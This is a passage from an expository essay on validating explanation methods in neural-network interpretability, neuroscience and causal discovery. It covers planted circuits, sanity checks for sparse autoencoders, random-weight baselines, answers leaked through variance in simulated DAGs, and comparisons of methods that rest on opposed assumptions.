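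Designing the best stimulation therefore requires some knowledge of the system under study. Ogino and colleagues recommend alternating between estimating the system and stimulating it. Their evidence comes from theory and simulations, mostly of linear systems. Better stimulation makes a linear model's weights more accurate, but the model still cannot represent an XOR.

### Planting a known mechanism

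When the true circuit is unknown, researchers often judge a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the result depends on the kind of ablation, and changing the kind can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. A better standard is a system whose workings are known because somebody designed it, like the microprocessor whose transistors Jonas and Kording removed.

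*Tracr* (2023) introduced a program that compiles readable code into the weights of a transformer, so that researchers know which components carry out each step. But compiled models are unrealistic. As Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*, most of their weights are zero and none of their features are in superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to follow the same programs, with three requirements:

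1. The model gives the right output.
2. If someone replaces the activity of a component in the circuit with its activity from another input, the output changes as the program dictates.
3. If someone does the same to a component outside the circuit, the output stays the same.

An earlier training method lacked the third requirement, and components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. The benchmark contains 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the name-mover circuit.

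Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, did better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, based mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown which was better. ACDC's performance did not differ significantly from that of EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that Rai and colleagues used.

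Planting a mechanism can distort the comparison. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because training had continued until the models passed every check. The small gradients may explain why subnetwork probing and a simpler version of EAP-IG, which both rely on gradients, did poorly. Both methods might do better on an ordinary network.

The planted circuits may not be completely correct either. When the researchers replaced components with their average values, only those in the circuit affected the output. When they set components to zero instead, some outside the circuit also affected it. The third requirement allows this because a component may contribute a constant amount, as the 12 neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment apparently did.

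A more serious limitation is that the training discourages backup components. If a backup restored the original output after someone replaced the main component's activity, the model would violate the second requirement. A method that removes one part at a time could therefore score well on these models and still miss the redundancy that is common in ordinary language models. To test whether a method misses backups, researchers would have to plant a circuit that has one.

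Gupta and colleagues defend the benchmark as a minimum standard because a method that fails on small, simple models is unlikely to succeed on large ones. This reasoning is sensible if the planting did not cause the failure. Success is harder to interpret because results from synthetic models may not carry over to naturally trained ones, a concern that Bayat Makou and colleagues cite. The MIB benchmark (2025) includes both kinds of model, but nobody knows the complete circuits of the naturally trained ones.

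More recently, in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried 30 planted circuits and added the eight that passed a quality check to the collection. They then trained a neural network on known circuits to recognise circuits in other models. They measured success by the area under a curve, roughly the chance that a real connection receives a higher score than an irrelevant one. The median was 0.946 on 16 models the network had not seen. However, a method that learns from planted circuits acquires assumptions about what circuits look like, and testing it on more planted circuits will tend to confirm those assumptions. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with planted circuits.

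### Planted features and leaked answers

Researchers can plant features as well as circuits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity in 100 dimensions by adding up about 20 active features at a time from a set of 3,200. They gave four kinds of sparse autoencoder the correct number of latents and level of sparsity.

When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version with some features much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction quality would not have noticed the difference.

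The data were sparse sums of independent features, as the method assumes, so the method could represent the true explanation. Its failure therefore doesn't fit the simplest account of a blind spot, in which a method's assumptions rule out the true explanation. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on the number of active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This stronger assumption helped reveal the planted features because it was correct.

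The size of the problem also matters. Earlier tests with planted features had more encouraging results, but they typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, compared with 32 times as many here.

In causal discovery, simulated data can leak the answer. Suppose a researcher simulates the chain x → z → y by giving x a variance of 1, then setting z to x plus noise and y to z plus noise, where each noise term is independent and has variance 1. The variances of x, z and y are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order. The independences alone fit three different graphs, as in the weather example, so the correct order comes from how the researcher generated the data.

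The clue depends on the units of measurement. If someone records y in units ten times larger, its variance falls from 3 to 0.03, and y appears to come first. A method that relies on variance could do very well in simulations and fail on real measurements. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald drew attention to this problem in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021). (A DAG is a graph whose arrows form no loops.) A simple check is to rescale every variable to a variance of 1 and see whether the method still works.

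### Running the explainer where there is nothing to find

Researchers can plant a known mechanism in a system to test whether an explainer misses it. They can also run the explainer on a system without the mechanism to see whether it reports one anyway. For neural networks, this second system is usually a copy with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted which other words would activate it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A further control replaced each word entering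 the model with new random noise every time it occurred, and the scores were close to chance.

These results plausibly arise because a random network still represents each word consistently, and its random calculations can preserve the structure of the text. If an input is x = Dz, where z has few active entries, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sparse combination of the columns of WD with the same z. A sparse autoencoder may therefore correctly describe structure that came from the text and that the network did not learn.

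The average scores also hide a difference between the latents in random and trained models. In the random models, latents usually responded to only one or a few words, and a description such as "the word 'span'" is easy to check. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are inadequate, not that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They also note an earlier study of board games in which the method found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

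Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. The table compares their baselines with fully trained autoencoders.

| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

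The small gaps make training seem less important than it is, because some of the best results came from a baseline that was only partly random. Its directions started out random but could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction could therefore reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with another direction at right angles to its starting point. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this baseline could learn a great deal.

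When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, one design explained only 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. In another design, scores for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Detecting a concept with a single latent still worked about as well. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

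Other researchers drew different lessons in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE … news?* One blames the evaluation and would bet that features from random networks are much worse. Another is not surprised that the method learns features of the data instead of the model. The second view is a bigger problem for anyone who treats latents as parts of a mechanism, because a concept can be present in a network's activity without affecting its output.

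Besides random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising one block of the network, randomly rotating the network's internal activity, or using a partly trained version. Each comparison tests something different, such as whether a concept was already present in the representation of individual words. Results from the trained network should be compared with those from the altered network, not just with chance. If a probe detects a concept with 80% accuracy in a trained network and 75% in a random one, and guessing would give 50%, most of its improvement over guessing doesn't come from training.

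Neuroscientists cannot randomize a monkey's brain, so Nejatbakhsh and colleagues altered the recordings instead. They created artificial recordings by jumping at random between moments when the system had been in almost the same state, which kept the large-scale patterns of activity but broke the causal links. They then treated an estimated link as significant only if it was stronger than those estimated from the artificial recordings.

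The most informative comparison uses two systems that differ only in whether they contain the mechanism. Testing only the system without it cannot reveal a blind spot, because an explainer that never reports anything would pass.

### Opposed assumptions on one system

Researchers can also compare explanation methods when the correct answer is unknown. The macaque study compared Granger causality and cross-mapping, which make opposed assumptions about randomness. Their disagreement showed that conclusions about this circuit depended on the method, but only the stimulation experiment showed which method predicted better. SpaDE and Temporal Feature Analysis allow similar comparisons for neural networks, since each changes an assumption of ordinary sparse autoencoders.

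Two opposed assumptions may fit the same data about equally well. *stefanhex s shortform* describes a weekend experiment that grouped a language model's activity patterns into clusters and replaced each pattern with the centre of its cluster. This explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders but less than better ones. Clustering assumes that each pattern belongs to one group, whereas a sparse autoencoder assumes that it is a sum of several features. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for either assumption, and stefanhex does not count the result for or against sparse autoencoders.

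An intervention could distinguish the two accounts where their predictions differ. Suppose a model represents "red car", "blue car", "red house" and "blue house". If "red" and "blue" are features that the model adds to "car" or "house", the change that turns its representation of "red car" into "blue car" should also turn "red house" into "blue house". If the four are unrelated clusters, we have no reason to expect this.

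Before attributing a difference between two methods' results to their assumptions, researchers need to know how much one method's results vary between runs. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. A similar overlap between two different designs would therefore be weak evidence that their assumptions caused the difference.

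Two explanations can also differ without either being false, as when one explainer reports a and another reports b for the output a OR b. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this kind of ambiguity calls for more targeted interventions. Narrowing the set of allowed explanations helps more when the ambiguity arises because many predictive models fit the data.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that they are right when their errors come from a shared assumption. Suppose each method decides whether links are present or absent and is wrong on about 20% of them. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on about 64% of the links and both are wrong on about 4%, so about 6% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If all the errors come from one shared assumption, the methods always agree and 20% of their answers are wrong.

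The earlier system in which two effects cancel is an example of this. The PC algorithm returns x → z ← y, and a method that scores whole graphs and penalizes extra links would choose the same graph, because that graph fits the data perfectly with one link fewer than the true graph. Both methods rely on faithfulness, which is false here. Similarly, pairwise Granger causality and cross-mapping make opposite assumptions about randomness, but both examine one pair of signals at a time, so both miss the links to Z when Z is the XOR of two series of coin tosses.

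### What each field can check

The three fields differ greatly in which of these tests they can use.

| Test | Neural networks | Brains | Causal discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an intervention | Cheap, on any part | Costly, at a few sites | Often impossible |
| Plant a known mechanism | Small models trained to follow a program | Simulated circuits | Simulated data |
| Remove the mechanism | Random weights | Altered recordings | Altered or simulated data |
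| Compare opposed assumptions | Possible, with interventions to settle disagreements | Possible, with limited interventions | Possible, but disagreements may remain |

Full access to an ordinary trained neural network does not give researchers its true explanation. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for such a model. Researchers are most certain of the explanation when they built the model for that purpose, but those models are much smaller and simpler than the ones they most want to understand.

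Neuroscientists know the wiring of a few natural circuits, such as the crab's pyloric circuit. In larger brains, electrodes typically record less than 1% of the neurons in a circuit, and finding a useful place to stimulate is slow and potentially harmful, so predictions from resting activity are valuable even when they don't identify a mechanism.

In causal discovery, comparing methods is often the only one of the four tests that researchers can apply directly to a real system. If they can also run experiments, a disagreement between methods can help them choose which to run. For example, if methods disagreed about the direct link from x to y in the system with cancelling effects, researchers could test that link by changing x while holding z fixed.
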